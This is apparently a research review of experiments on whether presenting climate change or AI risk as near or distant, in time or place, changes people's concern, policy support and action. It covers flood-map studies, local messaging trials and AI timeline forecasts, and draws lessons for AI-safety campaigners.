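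People in the control group worked more often for food than for the climate. The distance exercise shifted choices towards the climate by 3.55 percentage points relative to food, the largest shift Cutler and colleagues report. Two other exercises had similar effects. One used alarming facts (3.08 points), and the other described climate change as a threat to the national way of life (2.79 points).

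This is evidence that a near message can change behaviour, but the change is small. A shift of 3.55 points is less than half a choice out of the 12 that each charity received. The shift is also relative, so people may have worked more for the climate, less for the hungry, or some of both. A charity that wants more total effort from its supporters would need to know which of these happened.

The statistical evidence is moderately strong. If the distance exercise had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance about once in 80 tests, and the researchers ran 11 tests, one for each exercise. They also fitted a model in which effort reduces the value of a reward at a steady rate, and estimated that rate for each person and each charity. The distance exercise had a clearer effect on this rate. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests, so the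 result would still be statistically significant after correcting for the 11 tests.

The larger worry is that Cutler and colleagues excluded 48% of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the clicking task, for misunderstanding the instructions or missing more than a fifth of the choices. They had planned these exclusions in advance and had good reason for them, but they also found signs that the exclusions might explain why their result differed from the tree result. If so, the near message may help mainly with people who pay close attention, and many people in a campaign's audience don't.

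Vlasceanu and colleagues report that the distance exercise came first only on belief in the 63-country trial. Cutler and colleagues mistakenly write that it also came first on policy support and sharing.

### Raising intentions without reducing distance

Sinclair and colleagues tested 17 exercises against each other with 7,624 American adults who already believed in climate change. They asked people how much more or less they intended to do 12 things, such as eating vegan meals, donating and volunteering. Unlike the 63-country trial, this one also measured how distant climate change felt.

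The most effective exercise asked people to imagine themselves living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. Writing a letter to a child they knew, as if the child would read it as an adult, came a close second. Sinclair and colleagues found that neither exercise made climate change feel closer in time, place or social distance, which suggests they worked in some other way. Imagining the bad future made people angrier and more afraid, and raised their estimate of the risk. The letter also made people angrier, but more hopeful and determined too.

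If these results are right, people can become more frightened of a future event and more willing to prevent it while still thinking of it as just as far away. Felt nearness, the second step in the campaigner's chain, may therefore be unnecessary. By contrast, in an earlier experiment in Keller's review, people who wrote a letter to a future generation felt closer to the year 2050 than people who wrote an essay. However, the two studies asked about different things, and people can feel close to 2050 without feeling close to climate change.

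One comparison does favour a personal message. Intentions rose among participants who imagined the bad future happening to a fictional character, but they rose more among those who imagined the same future happening to themselves. Putting the reader in the story may therefore help even if it doesn't change their answers to questions about distance.

The tournament gives another example of a belief that seems important but doesn't lead to action. Exercises that taught people how much various actions reduce emissions made them think those actions had more impact, but didn't make them intend to do more. Telling people their carbon footprint, as is usually advised, failed in the same way.

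People can state an intention without acting on it, and Sinclair and colleagues did not check what participants later did. The sample also excluded anyone who doubted climate change or its human causes, and it contained more liberals than conservatives.

### Why the trials look better than the reviews

The reviews and the large trials disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most experiments with 330 people would miss a true effect of about 0.1 SD, but one with nearly 60,000 would detect it clearly. So van Valkengoed and colleagues and Vlasceanu and colleagues can both be right when the former say that reducing distance does not *reliably* increase action and the latter say that it raised belief by 2.3 points.

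Keller's review and the tournaments also compared different things. Many of the experiments in the review gave one group a near message and another a distant one, and had no group that received neither. If both messages raise concern, the difference between them will be smaller than the near message's full effect. The tournaments compared each exercise with no climate message at all, so their results include the effects of everything in the exercise, such as learning facts and thinking about the subject for several minutes. That comparison suits a campaigner deciding whether to send a message, but it can't show whether a near message works better than a distant one.

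The exercises also asked more of people than an ordinary message does. Most earlier experiments used a text, a video or pictures, but participants in the tournaments had to describe the harm to their own family and community. People may find their own examples more convincing than a stranger's, but few who see an advertisement or a news story will write several sentences about it. In the 63-country trial, the researchers excluded the 29% of those who finished but failed an attention check or a practice task. The trial's estimates therefore describe paid or volunteer participants who had read carefully.

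The choice of outcome matters at least as much. Van Valkengoed and colleagues asked about climate action, while the distance exercise had its clearest effect on belief. Rode's averages fall from 0.12 SD for belief to 0.01 SD for policy support, and the two behavioural tasks in the later trials gave opposite results. The 2.3-point gain was in belief, so it doesn't show that near messages lead to action.

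An effect of 0.1 SD might still be worthwhile to a campaigner if the message is cheap and reaches millions of people. But the distance exercise relied on recent disasters in the reader's region, which AI campaigners don't have. Vlasceanu and colleagues also didn't test a version with the same facts and writing task but disasters on another continent. The 2.3 points might therefore be due as much to five minutes of thinking about climate change as to any feeling that it was close.

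## Does showing harm to someone's own home or town raise concern?

The 63-country trial could not separate the effect of describing local disasters from the rest of its distance exercise. Other researchers have tested local messages more directly, by changing the place a message describes or showing people a flood map of their own street. Some of these messages raised concern or prompted small actions, but the flood maps, the most personal of them, mostly made people less worried about themselves.

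### Two reasons why a local message might work

Self-interest is the simpler reason. Someone whose house may flood stands to lose money and perhaps the house, so a message about that risk may give them a new reason to care.

The other reason is place attachment, the emotional bond between a person and a place. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (Nobel and Hiscox, 2025) explains that people who care strongly about a place are more likely to want to protect it and more willing to make an effort to do so. Researchers usually measure the bond with a questionnaire that names the place. People rate how much they agree with statements such as that they are very attached to it or that nowhere else compares with it, and their score is the average of their ratings. Some questionnaires also separately measure how much a place is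 part of someone's identity and how much they depend on it for the things they like to do.

A person can have a financial reason to worry about a town without being attached to it, or the reverse. A landlord may own flats in a town he has never visited, and someone who left her home town 30 years ago may love it but own nothing there.

### Experiments in which nearness helped

Scannell and Gifford (2013) tested local messages on 324 residents of three regions of British Columbia. Some read about the effects of climate change on their own area, others read about its effects around the world, and a control group read nothing. People who received the local message were more engaged with climate change. Women and people who felt more attached to their area were also more engaged.

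Scannell and Gifford's study is better evidence that local messages increase engagement than that place attachment explains why. They could assign messages at random but not attachment, and people who love where they live may differ from their neighbours in many other ways. If local messages work by appealing to attachment, they should work better on attached people than on everyone else. Finding that attachment and the local message each went with more engagement doesn't show this.

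Local and global messages also tend to describe different harms. Heinz, Koessler and Engel (2023), in *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation*, repeat the criticism that researchers have compared local infestations of mountain pine beetle with the global problem of melting polar ice. Readers might care more about dying forests than about melting ice even if the forests were far away.

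Heinz and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the harm the same. They had 383 people in Germany read an interview with a flood victim and then write a short newspaper article about it. Only the victim's name and home varied:

- Paul Weber, from the small German town of Rhüden;
- Samudra Sudarshan, from a town of similar size in India;
- Samudra Sudarshan, living in Germany.

Of the people who read about Paul Weber, a flood victim in Germany, 31% gave an email address to receive a link to a climate petition, compared with 17% of those who read about the flood victim in India. People who read about Samudra Sudarshan in Germany were about as willing to do so as those who read about Paul Weber, which suggests that the difference came from the place rather than the name. With about 130 people in each group, the true gap between the German and Indian floods could plausibly be anywhere from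 4 to 24 percentage points.

But the nearer flood did not increase donations to a climate charity or approval of 12 climate policies, such as higher carbon taxes and a motorway speed limit. Heinz and colleagues think the burden on people explains part of this. Giving an email address takes almost no effort, while the policies would restrict people's lives. They point out that at least one earlier study that found an effect on policy views asked about less painful measures, such as tax rebates.

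For most participants in this experiment, "near" meant the same country, since few of them can have lived close to Rhüden. "Near" also meant the same country in another favourable result. APSIA's *Communicating about climate change more effective when stories about those displaced hit…* reports that Americans grew more concerned, and more supportive of policies to cut emissions, after reading about other Americans whom climate change had forced to move within the US. Few near messages have increased support for such policies.

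In *The Future is Now*, Jones, Hine and Marks (2017) gave 333 Australians either a near or a distant account of climate change, then measured four kinds of felt distance, along with concern and intentions to cut emissions. The near message affected concern and intentions through how certain climate change seemed and how similar its victims seemed to the reader, but not through how geographically distant it felt. A message about someone's own region may therefore work mainly by making the threat seem real.

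That conclusion is tentative because Jones and colleagues could randomly assign the message but not the feeling of certainty, and they had no control group.

Few researchers check whether people act. In *Climate Change in Your Backyard*, Sparks surveyed 604 Californians and recorded whether they took a political action during the survey. About 55% did. Feeling close to climate change correlated at 0.45 with how likely people said they were to act, but only at 0.17 with whether they acted.

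Sparks also offers weak evidence that local climate messages increase action. According to the Climate Advocacy Lab's summary of Sparks, Californians who read that climate change was close in time and place wrote 11% more messages to policymakers than a placebo group did. But the paper's abstract describes the Californian result only as a correlation. The experimental evidence comes from a separate sample of 609 Americans, who each considered the national issue they thought most important.

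### Experiments in which it did not

For *Local is not always better* (2016), Schoenefeld and McCauley measured people's values, then gave one group information about climate impacts around Vermont, another information about impacts elsewhere in the world, and a third nothing (described in Climate Outreach's *Is local always better*). Whichever information people received, those with strong self-transcendent values, meaning concern for others and for nature, were more concerned about climate change. Halperin and Walton (2018) tried a local message about California's drought and did not find a general advantage for it either. Heinz and colleagues list several more experiments in which nearer effects changed neither people's intentions nor their support for policy.

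Appeals to self-interest can also reduce action. In *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?*, Levine and Kline worked with an environmental organisation that emailed a clean-energy petition to 100,708 people, mainly women over 30. A third received the organisation's usual appeal, a third also read that climate change would harm public health, and the rest read that clean energy would bring health benefits.

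| Email | Signatures (from about 33,600 emails each) |
|---|---|
| Usual appeal | 321 |
| Usual appeal plus harm to health | 269 |
| Usual appeal plus benefits to health | 366 |

The drop from 321 to 269 is unlikely to be due to chance, though the rise to 366 could be. Levine and Kline suggest that the warning reminded people of health problems they already had, which made them feel they had less time and energy for politics.

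A survey of 526 people tested this idea. Among those who had faced a family health emergency in the past year, the warning seemed to raise concern slightly, but it cut the share who joined a climate group's mailing list from 35% to 18%. Among everyone else, the share rose from 19% to 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The survey is less convincing than the emails. Among people who got no warning, those who had faced an emergency joined the list almost twice as often as those who hadn't, and Levine and Kline say it is difficult to draw firm conclusions from that gap. If the 35% rate among those who had faced an emergency was high by chance, the warning's effect was smaller than it looks.

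### What happened when people saw their own street on a flood map

Governments and campaigners have invested in online maps that show how far the sea may reach into a particular neighbourhood. In 2019 Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel published a test of such maps on 2,201 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern*. Some residents, chosen at random, saw a map of their own zip code with the sea one metre higher.

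People who saw the map were less concerned about sea-level rise than people who didn't. Concern fell mainly among those who accept climate science. It fell somewhat less in zip codes that face extreme flooding, but many people in places with some projected flooding also became less concerned. People who saw the map were no less willing to pay for protection against the sea.

Coast Reporter's *Are sea level rise maps sinking people's belief in climate change* explains that Mildenberger did not know how widespread the reaction was outside the Bay Area, which is famously progressive. He and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 1,243 people in California, Florida, New Jersey and Virginia, although 737 of them again lived in the Bay Area. All the participants lived near the edge of the zone that the sea may flood by 2100. This time the map marked each participant's house.

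*Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities* (Mildenberger, Marlon and colleagues) reports that seeing a sea-level rise map lowered the harm people expected for themselves by 0.58 SD if their house was just outside the flood zone and, more surprisingly, by 0.37 SD if it was inside. These effects are about four to six times as large as the 0.1 SD that climate messages typically achieve, and in the opposite direction. The map did not significantly change how much harm people expected for their community or for future generations.

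Risa Palm and Toby Bolsen reported in 2020 that South Florida residents who saw maps of future flooding around their homes were, on average, less likely than other residents to say that climate change was happening.

### Why a flood map can reassure people

A local flood map shows many people that their own street will stay dry. Those who had expected it to flood may reasonably worry less, so a map's average effect on concern depends on what people believed before they saw it.

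Imagine two coastal towns with 100 homes each. In the first, everyone is vaguely worried about their home, while in the second hardly anyone is. Residents then see a map that places 20 of their town's homes in the flood zone. Afterward, in both towns, the people in the zone rate their worry about their own home at 80 out of 100, and those outside it rate theirs at 20.

| | Average worry before | Average worry after | Change |
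|---|---|---|---|
| Worried town | 50 | 32 | −18 |
| Unworried town | 10 | 32 | +22 |

People in both towns see the same map and end up with the same beliefs, but the map seems to backfire in one town and succeed in the other. In each town, the 20 people who will be flooded become more worried. In the town that was more worried beforehand, average worry falls only because four times as many people get good news as bad.

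Reassurance of this kind can explain why the map lowered concern among people just outside the flood zone, but it doesn't easily explain the drop among people inside it. Their map showed their own house permanently under water by 2100, which was probably no better than they had feared. Coastal residents, even those in the zone, tended to think of sea-level rise as a problem for other people, so most of them probably weren't expecting a disaster at home. The estimate for people inside the zone is less certain than the estimate for those just outside it, but the true effect is unlikely to be a large increase in concern.

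One possible explanation is that many residents don't expect to be alive in 2100. Another is that people sometimes detach themselves from information that would frighten them, as *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* notes. A third, from the 2035 Initiative's brief on the first experiment, is that a map's overhead view may draw residents' attention to whether water reaches their own property and away from flooded roads and damage to the local economy.

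A further test in the Bay Area favours the third explanation. Mildenberger and colleagues told some residents how much longer sea-level rise would make their commute, again around 2100. This raised the harm residents expected for themselves by 0.22 SD, and they also expected more harm to distant groups. If the late date were the whole problem, the commuting information should have failed too. Flooded roads affect people even if their own house stays dry, so the information reassured almost nobody. But the researchers did not test a map of flooded roads, so the difference might partly come from using words instead of a picture.

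Local information can also include benefits of climate change, such as milder winters. Real Good Center's *For action on the climate keep your messages local* describes research by Wiest, Raymond and Clawson, who gave some people a message about moderate benefits. The message made supporters of every party see climate change as less severe, both locally and nationally.

### Protecting a home and supporting a policy

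The clearest success for a local message comes from Nobel and Hiscox's experiment on protecting homes. In December 2023, just before the Australian summer, a bank emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in bushfire-prone parts of New South Wales. Half the emails named the customer's suburb in the subject line and header. The rest of the email was the same for everyone and mentioned the suburb once.

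Naming the suburb at the top doubled the share of people who clicked on a link to learn more, from 0.48% to 0.96%. That is 62 people instead of 31, or about one extra click for every 200 emails. This may still be worthwhile for a bank, since adding a suburb to an email costs almost nothing. The local version did not clearly lead more people to *open* the email, so it may have done more than get the email noticed. But some email systems automatically record messages as opened, so the open rate is unreliable.

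The email also advised people to clear leaves from their gutters, look after the lawn and remove anything that could burn. Nobel and Hiscox argue that it met two conditions that Brügger and other psychologists have set for local messages: the place must matter to the reader, and the reader must feel able to respond to the threat.

A homeowner who clears the gutters gets most of the benefit. Someone who supports a carbon tax gets a tiny share of a worldwide benefit, and their support barely affects whether the tax passes. Self-interest is therefore a stronger reason to protect one's house than to support climate policy. We can't tell from the clicks whether the local email made anyone more supportive of cutting emissions or led anyone to clear their gutters.

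Other studies suggest that local concern leads to local protection. In a survey of 162 Californian farmers by Haden and colleagues, those more worried about local water and heat were more likely to adapt to climate change, such as by changing irrigation, while those more concerned about the climate worldwide were more likely to cut emissions. In the second flood-map experiment, people inside the flood zone became more supportive of flood insurance even though they expected less harm to themselves. They did not become more supportive of costlier measures, such as limiting development in flood zones. *Unintended consequences of using maps to communicate sea-level rise* (2024) also reports that the maps did not make people more willing to contribute personally.

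Living with a threat might affect policy views more than reading about it does. In *Rising Seas, Rising Concerns*, Reny, Reeves and Christenson (2022) analysed answers from more than 519,000 survey respondents and voting returns from nearly 30,000 precincts. They argue that vulnerability to sea-level rise has lasting effects on opinion, though many researchers doubt that direct experience of climate harm generally does. People on a vulnerable coast may see flooded streets and talk about them with neighbours for years, and seeing one map of the risk can't reproduce that. They also chose where to live, so they may differ from people inland for reasons unrelated to the sea.

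### AI catastrophe has no flood map

Nobody can map which streets an AI catastrophe would reach. Campaigners who want to show how AI could harm a particular town therefore have to imagine a scenario, such as an AI system shutting down the town's water pumps, or point to smaller harms, such as noise from a nearby data center.

An imagined scenario, such as a story about the local waterworks, is conjecture, so it lacks the certainty that seemed to matter in Jones's experiment. A flood projection is more certain because it is based on measured land heights and well-understood physics.

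The story might even reassure people, as the flood maps did. A reader who knows that engineers run the town's pumps by hand may decide that she is safe, though the pumps were only an example. If AI caused human extinction, people in every town would die. A local scenario can make this threat seem limited to particular places, and some readers will believe they can escape it.

The commuting result suggests that it is better to describe damage to systems that everyone in an area shares, such as electricity, payments or hospitals. Few readers could then conclude that they were safe because of where they live. But commuters know what traffic jams are like and can easily believe in longer ones, whereas many people doubt that AI could take down a power grid.

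Real local harms are easier to believe, but any concern they raise may lead people to protect themselves rather than support policies to prevent catastrophe. Residents who keep out a data center get the quiet they wanted even if AI companies face no safety standards. Homeowners also have no household precaution that would make their families safer from an AI catastrophe.

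## Can presenting a risk as distant increase support for acting on it?

A distant message may sometimes work better than a near one. Maps of flooding in their own streets made many people less worried about themselves. In an experiment on AI forecasts, people worried more about transformative AI (AI able to do most human work) when it was forecast for 2060 than when it was forecast for 2026. Psychologists have suggested several reasons: harm elsewhere can look more severe, people accept burdens more readily if they start later, and thinking about the distant future may bring out people's principles or their wish to be remembered well.

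The best evidence is for delaying the costs of a policy. This is a reason to start a tax later, but it doesn't show that campaigners should describe the danger itself as far away.

### Harm elsewhere can look worse

In *Framing and Communicating Climate Change*, Spence and Pidgeon (2010) gave 161 psychology students in Cardiff about 900 words on the effects of climate change. Half read about effects in the UK and South Wales, then saw a map of Cardiff with the sea five and ten metres higher. The other half read about effects in continental Europe and saw a similar map of Rome, which the researchers chose because its coastline and flooded area resembled Cardiff's.

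Students who read the distant text, about Europe, rated the effects of climate change as more severe on average than those who read about home (4.04 against 3.81 out of 5, a difference of about a third of an SD). But they were not more supportive of action. Their attitudes to limiting climate change were slightly less favourable (3.60 against 3.78), though that gap could easily be due to chance.

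This is one small study, and 139 of the 161 students were women. Something other than distance may also explain the result. Students may have thought flooding in Rome was worse than flooding in Cardiff because Rome is much larger and full of ancient monuments. The distant text also covered a continent, while the local one covered a single country.

Heinz and colleagues cite several other studies, some large and international, which suggest that people tend to see distant environmental problems as more serious than nearby ones. They also cite an exception from China, where people judged water pollution more severe in their own area or in a remote part of the country than on a fictional island.

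In an experiment by Heinz and colleagues, Germans were less willing to sign a petition after reading about a flood in India than after reading about the same flood in Germany. A British survey by Spence and colleagues is sometimes used to argue that distant harm motivates people because, as Heinz and colleagues summarise it, people who expected climate change to hurt developing countries were more concerned and more willing to act. But anyone who follows the subject closely will have learned that poor countries face some of the worst effects, and such people are probably more concerned to begin with. People may also sympathise with developing countries because they see them as vulnerable, whatever the distance.

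Heinz and colleagues suggest that distance may make harm look worse but also make people feel less responsible for it and less able to prevent it. If these effects roughly cancel out, an experiment that measures only support for action will find no effect of distance.

Separating distance from severity is difficult. Schuldt, Rickard and Yang (2018) noted that some experiments had changed both at once, as with the pine beetles and the polar ice. Even changing a date can change how bad the harm sounds. Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016) used "departure dates", the years in which places' climates leave their historical ranges for good. An earlier departure date brings the change closer, but it also means the place will spend more of the century in unfamiliar weather.

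### People accept costs more readily when they start later

Many people think they should support a higher fuel price because it would reduce pollution, but don't want to pay it. In *Future lock-in*, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) tested whether such people would be more likely to support the increase if it started later. In one experiment, participants read about a law that would raise fuel prices. Half were told it would start in a few years, and the rest that it would start as soon as possible. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, more people supported the law when it was set to start later.

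Rogers and Bazerman found the same preference in four experiments with more than 900 people in total. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, write that the policies included limits on fishing, which would make fish more expensive, and a plan to increase people's savings. The researchers chose policies that people said they should support more strongly than they wanted to. The results may not apply to policies that people dislike on principle, or to those they would happily adopt immediately.

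Rogers and Bazerman attribute part of the effect to abstract thinking. On this account, a fuel tax that starts in several years makes people think of cleaner air, while one that starts now makes them think of the price at the pump. That explanation now looks doubtful, because Calderon's replication found that distance in time barely changes how abstractly people think. A simpler explanation is that a delay gives people time to prepare, as Milkman and colleagues point out. Drivers could keep their present cars for several years and then buy more efficient ones, and they can see the advantage of that without thinking more abstractly.

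Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Milkman and colleagues describe a study by Anna Breman of monthly donors to a charity who had agreed to give more. Donors asked to start the higher payments in two months raised their donations by 32% more than those asked to start in one month.

But offering a delay doesn't always help. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5,000 university employees who were not paying into their retirement plan. They invited some to start saving immediately and let others choose between starting immediately and within the next several months. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, offering the choice did not raise saving, UCLA Anderson Review reports. Of those invited to start immediately, 7.5% did so, compared with 5.6% of those who could also choose to wait.

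One explanation is that employees took the offer of a delay as a sign that saving wasn't urgent. Participants in the fuel experiment had less reason to draw that conclusion, because each saw only one start date. Voters might still conclude that a grave danger isn't urgent if a government announces a law against it and then delays the law for years.

### Principles and legacies

Distance might also increase support because, according to construal level theory, people rely more on their values when they think about distant events. *When Values Matter* (Eyal et al., 2009) reported that people's values predicted their plans for the distant future better than their plans for the near future. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) reported that people also judge distant acts more strictly. Their participants read about a brother and sister who had sex once, using contraception. The researchers expected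 those who imagined it happening next year to think "incest" and pay less attention to the contraception.

Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, set out to build on the result about strict judgements but found the opposite. They had 34 students write about either *why* or *how* to stay healthy, to encourage abstract or concrete thinking, and then judge four wrongs, including the one about the siblings. The students who had thought concretely judged the wrongs more harshly, by about 1 standard deviation. Three more experiments gave similar results. They then repeated one of the original experiments by Eyal's team on distance in time, and again found the reverse.

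These samples were tiny, so neither side's results deserve much confidence. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, which found no effect of distance in time, also pooled results on abstract and concrete thinking from 163 people in three laboratories. Concrete thinking again made judgements harsher, by about a third of a standard deviation, which contradicts the theory. The only result that supported the theory was on social distance. Participants in that test judged each act from either their own viewpoint or that of someone they knew, so the result may only show that people think others are stricter than themselves.

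Publication practices may have hidden some of the evidence against the theory. Gong and Medin say that editors at first would not publish their findings unless they could explain why these differed from the findings Eyal's team had already published.

Appeals to legacy look more promising. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, had some participants write about what they would like future generations to remember them for. These participants then gave more to an environmental charity and expressed stronger intentions to protect the environment than the others did. This was a single experiment, but the 63-country trial offers some further evidence, because the letter to a child raised support for climate policy more than any other exercise.

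A legacy appeal asks people to care about those who will live long after them, but the danger itself doesn't have to be distant. A campaigner could make the same appeal about a danger that begins this year. Both studies therefore support talking about future generations, but not telling people that the harm is decades away.

### Are voters impatient, or do they doubt the government?

The strongest argument against presenting a risk as distant is that people are less willing to pay for benefits that arrive late. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews studied whether this is because voters are impatient or because they doubt that the benefits will ever come.

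Suppose a government offers to tax a voter now and pay her back with interest in 40 years. She may refuse out of impatience, because she cares less about having money later, even if repayment is certain. She may also refuse out of doubt. Even if she cares just as much about the later money, she may expect some future government to spend it on something else, or suspect that the plan will fail because forecasts over 40 years often go wrong.

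In the first wave of an experiment reported in *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), 1,067 American adults read that Social Security, the US public pension programme, would run short of money. People would then face tax rises and benefit cuts of $300 a year each. A reform could prevent this by imposing smaller tax rises and benefit cuts immediately and saving the money. The researchers varied whether the shortage would begin in five, ten or 40 years.

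Support for the reform was 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when the shortage was described as 40 years away rather than five, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The gap might have been wider if people had fully believed the later date. Half of those who read "40 years" said afterwards that the shortage was no more than 20 years away.

A voter could also reject the later benefit because it is a worse investment, since $300 in 40 years is worth less than $300 in five. To test this, Jacobs and Matthews made the benefit larger in some of the delayed versions, so that the rate of return stayed the same. Timing mattered just as much in those versions.

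Jacobs and Matthews concluded that the main problem was doubt about the government. Among people who thought the government wastes a lot of tax money, willingness to pay for the reform fell by 18 points out of 100 as the benefit moved from five years away to 40. Among people who had more trust in government spending, timing made no detectable difference. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), they add that they found little evidence that people opposed the reform because they might not live to benefit from it.

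The effect of timing is better established than this explanation for it. The researchers could not assign trust at random. The pattern also did not appear when they used a standard three-question measure of trust. It was clearest when they used only the question about waste, only the measure of willingness to pay, and only the respondents who had read nothing about whether the plan would work. Trying several combinations makes it more likely that one will show a pattern by chance. Researchers in Finland later ran a different kind of experiment on the timing of policy rewards. People only slightly preferred earlier rewards, and trust did not change the effect of timing.

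Jacobs and Matthews also tried to reduce doubt directly by telling some people that experts expected the reform to work and that similar reforms had gone smoothly. In the first wave, this reassurance barely changed how likely people thought the reform was to succeed, and it did not weaken the effect of timing. In their 2013 summary, which came after a second wave, they report that the reassurance did weaken the effect of timing.

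If doubt is the problem, campaigners can reduce it without changing any dates. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the law reserved the money for those purposes in a trust fund.

### A distant harm, a distant cost or a distant benefit?

The studies' results seem to conflict partly because each study presented something different as distant. Rogers and Bazerman delayed the cost of a policy, Jacobs and Matthews delayed its benefit, and Spence and Pidgeon described the harm as happening in another country.

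A hypothetical coastal town expects serious floods to begin in ten years. Its council proposes building a barrier by then and paying for it with a local tax that starts next year. The table changes one part of the proposal at a time.

| What moves further away | New version | Likely effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| The cost | The tax starts in five years | Rises |
| The benefit | The barrier takes 30 years to build | Falls |
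| The harm | Serious floods begin in 40 years | Probably falls |

Delaying the tax should increase support, as it did with the fuel law. A barrier that takes 30 years to build should be less popular, because the town would go unprotected through 20 years of floods and residents may doubt that six or seven future councils will all keep paying for it.

The effect of delaying the floods is harder to judge because the delay also postpones the benefit. The barrier would be ready in ten years but would protect nobody for another 30. In the Social Security experiment, a later shortage also meant a later benefit from preventing it. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the fall in support came from waiting longer for the benefit and how much came from feeling less threatened.

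Spence and Pidgeon changed the place but not the date, so their result gives the council no reason to expect that later floods will look worse. If the council also changed the place, and asked residents to pay for a barrier in Rome, the barrier wouldn't protect them.

The council might do best to say that the floods are ten years away and start the tax in five years. But none of these experiments varied both dates, so they can't show whether residents would see the delay as a fair chance to prepare or as a sign that the floods aren't urgent.

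## Does telling people that advanced AI will arrive soon raise concern?

The easiest way for a campaigner to make AI catastrophe feel near is to change the date. In the largest published test of AI forecasts with different dates, nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned. Americans who read that AI would take people's jobs worried somewhat more about it, but the date made little difference, and none of the forecasts changed which policies they supported.

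Political scientists Anil Menon (UC Merced) and Baobao Zhang (Syracuse University) tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (The Journal of Politics, 2025). They asked about unemployment rather than catastrophe, so their results are only indirect evidence about warnings of extinction.

### One text with three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date for this "transformative AI" was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read no forecast.

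Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), limits on automation, money for retraining workers and more funding for AI research.

Comparing the control group with everyone else shows the effect of reading that experts expect AI to take jobs. A campaigner choosing between a message with a near date and one with a distant date needs to compare the 2026, 2030 and 2060 groups with each other, because that shows the effect of the date.

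| Outcome | Any forecast, compared with none | A shorter timeline, compared with a longer one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected date of automation | Perhaps somewhat sooner | No meaningful change |
| Concern about job loss | A modest increase | Generally no increase |
| Universal basic income | No change in support | Generally no increase |
| Limits on automation | No change in support | Generally no increase |
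| Job retraining | No change in support | Generally no increase |

The results for expected dates come from a UC Merced press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), which is inconsistent about worry. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later reports that people who read of an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than people given a distant date. In the abstract of their article, Menon and Zhang report no general increase in worry, which is the safer version to follow.

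The most likely reason for the overall pattern is that all three texts had the same main message. Many people who associate automation with factories may be surprised to read that experts expect it to reach nurses and teachers, and that could worry them whatever the predicted year.

The finding on policy fits Zhang's earlier work. In three experiments summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), she found that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Those experiments predate ChatGPT, so the lack of change in policy support in 2024 was probably not specific to that year or that text.

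### Was 2026 too soon to believe?

Menon and Zhang's most surprising result is that only the 2060 forecast, the most distant one, significantly raised worry about job loss. They suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the question was about losing jobs within the next decade, and that the 2060 forecast produced more of this worry than the 2026 one.

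The 2026 forecast may have had little effect because readers did not find it credible. A nurse who reads that AI may replace her within two years can look around her ward, see no sign of it and dismiss the text.

But credibility alone doesn't explain why the 2060 forecast made people worry more about the next decade. Someone who fully believed that transformative AI would arrive in 2060 would have little reason to fear for her job before 2034, and might even be relieved. Perhaps readers imagined jobs disappearing gradually, with heavy losses well before 2060. Or perhaps they forgot the year and remembered only that some credible-sounding experts expect AI to replace nurses.

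Surveys also suggest that many Americans would not have found 2026 absurdly early. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that the public's median guess in 2023 was two years to artificial general intelligence, so a forecast of 2026 would have seemed slightly late to anyone who shared that guess. Even in an early pilot survey described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 at 44%.

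However, people can believe that very capable AI will exist in 2026 without believing that it will have replaced teachers by then, because schools may be slow to adopt it and parents may object. People may also give an early date for "general intelligence" without having thought much about what it means. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey of AI forecasts, asked about a specific ability, the public expected slower progress than experts did. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median member of the public thought AI would not reliably complete eight-hour software tasks until 2037, while the median expert said 2030.

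So the surveys weaken the credibility explanation but do not rule it out. Menon and Zhang offer it only tentatively, and they did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

The effects of the 2060 and 2026 texts may also differ less than they seem to. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and two groups had to differ by about 0.11 SD for the difference to be statistically significant. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 SD over the control group and the 2026 text raised it by 0.09 SD. Only the 2060 result would be significant, but the two texts would differ by just 0.04 SD, which could easily be chance.

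The number of questions makes a chance result even more likely. Three forecasts and at least eight outcomes allow at least 24 comparisons with the control group, and about one in 20 would come out significant even if the texts had no effect. Until someone repeats the result, it is too weak for campaigners to conclude that a date of 2060 is more alarming than 2026.

### A forecast people read but did not adopt

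A timeline message can only work as intended if it changes when people expect AI to arrive. The question about when AI would automate people's jobs is therefore close to a manipulation check. According to UC Merced, the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when people thought job losses would occur, so they seem not to have shifted expectations about AI's arrival.

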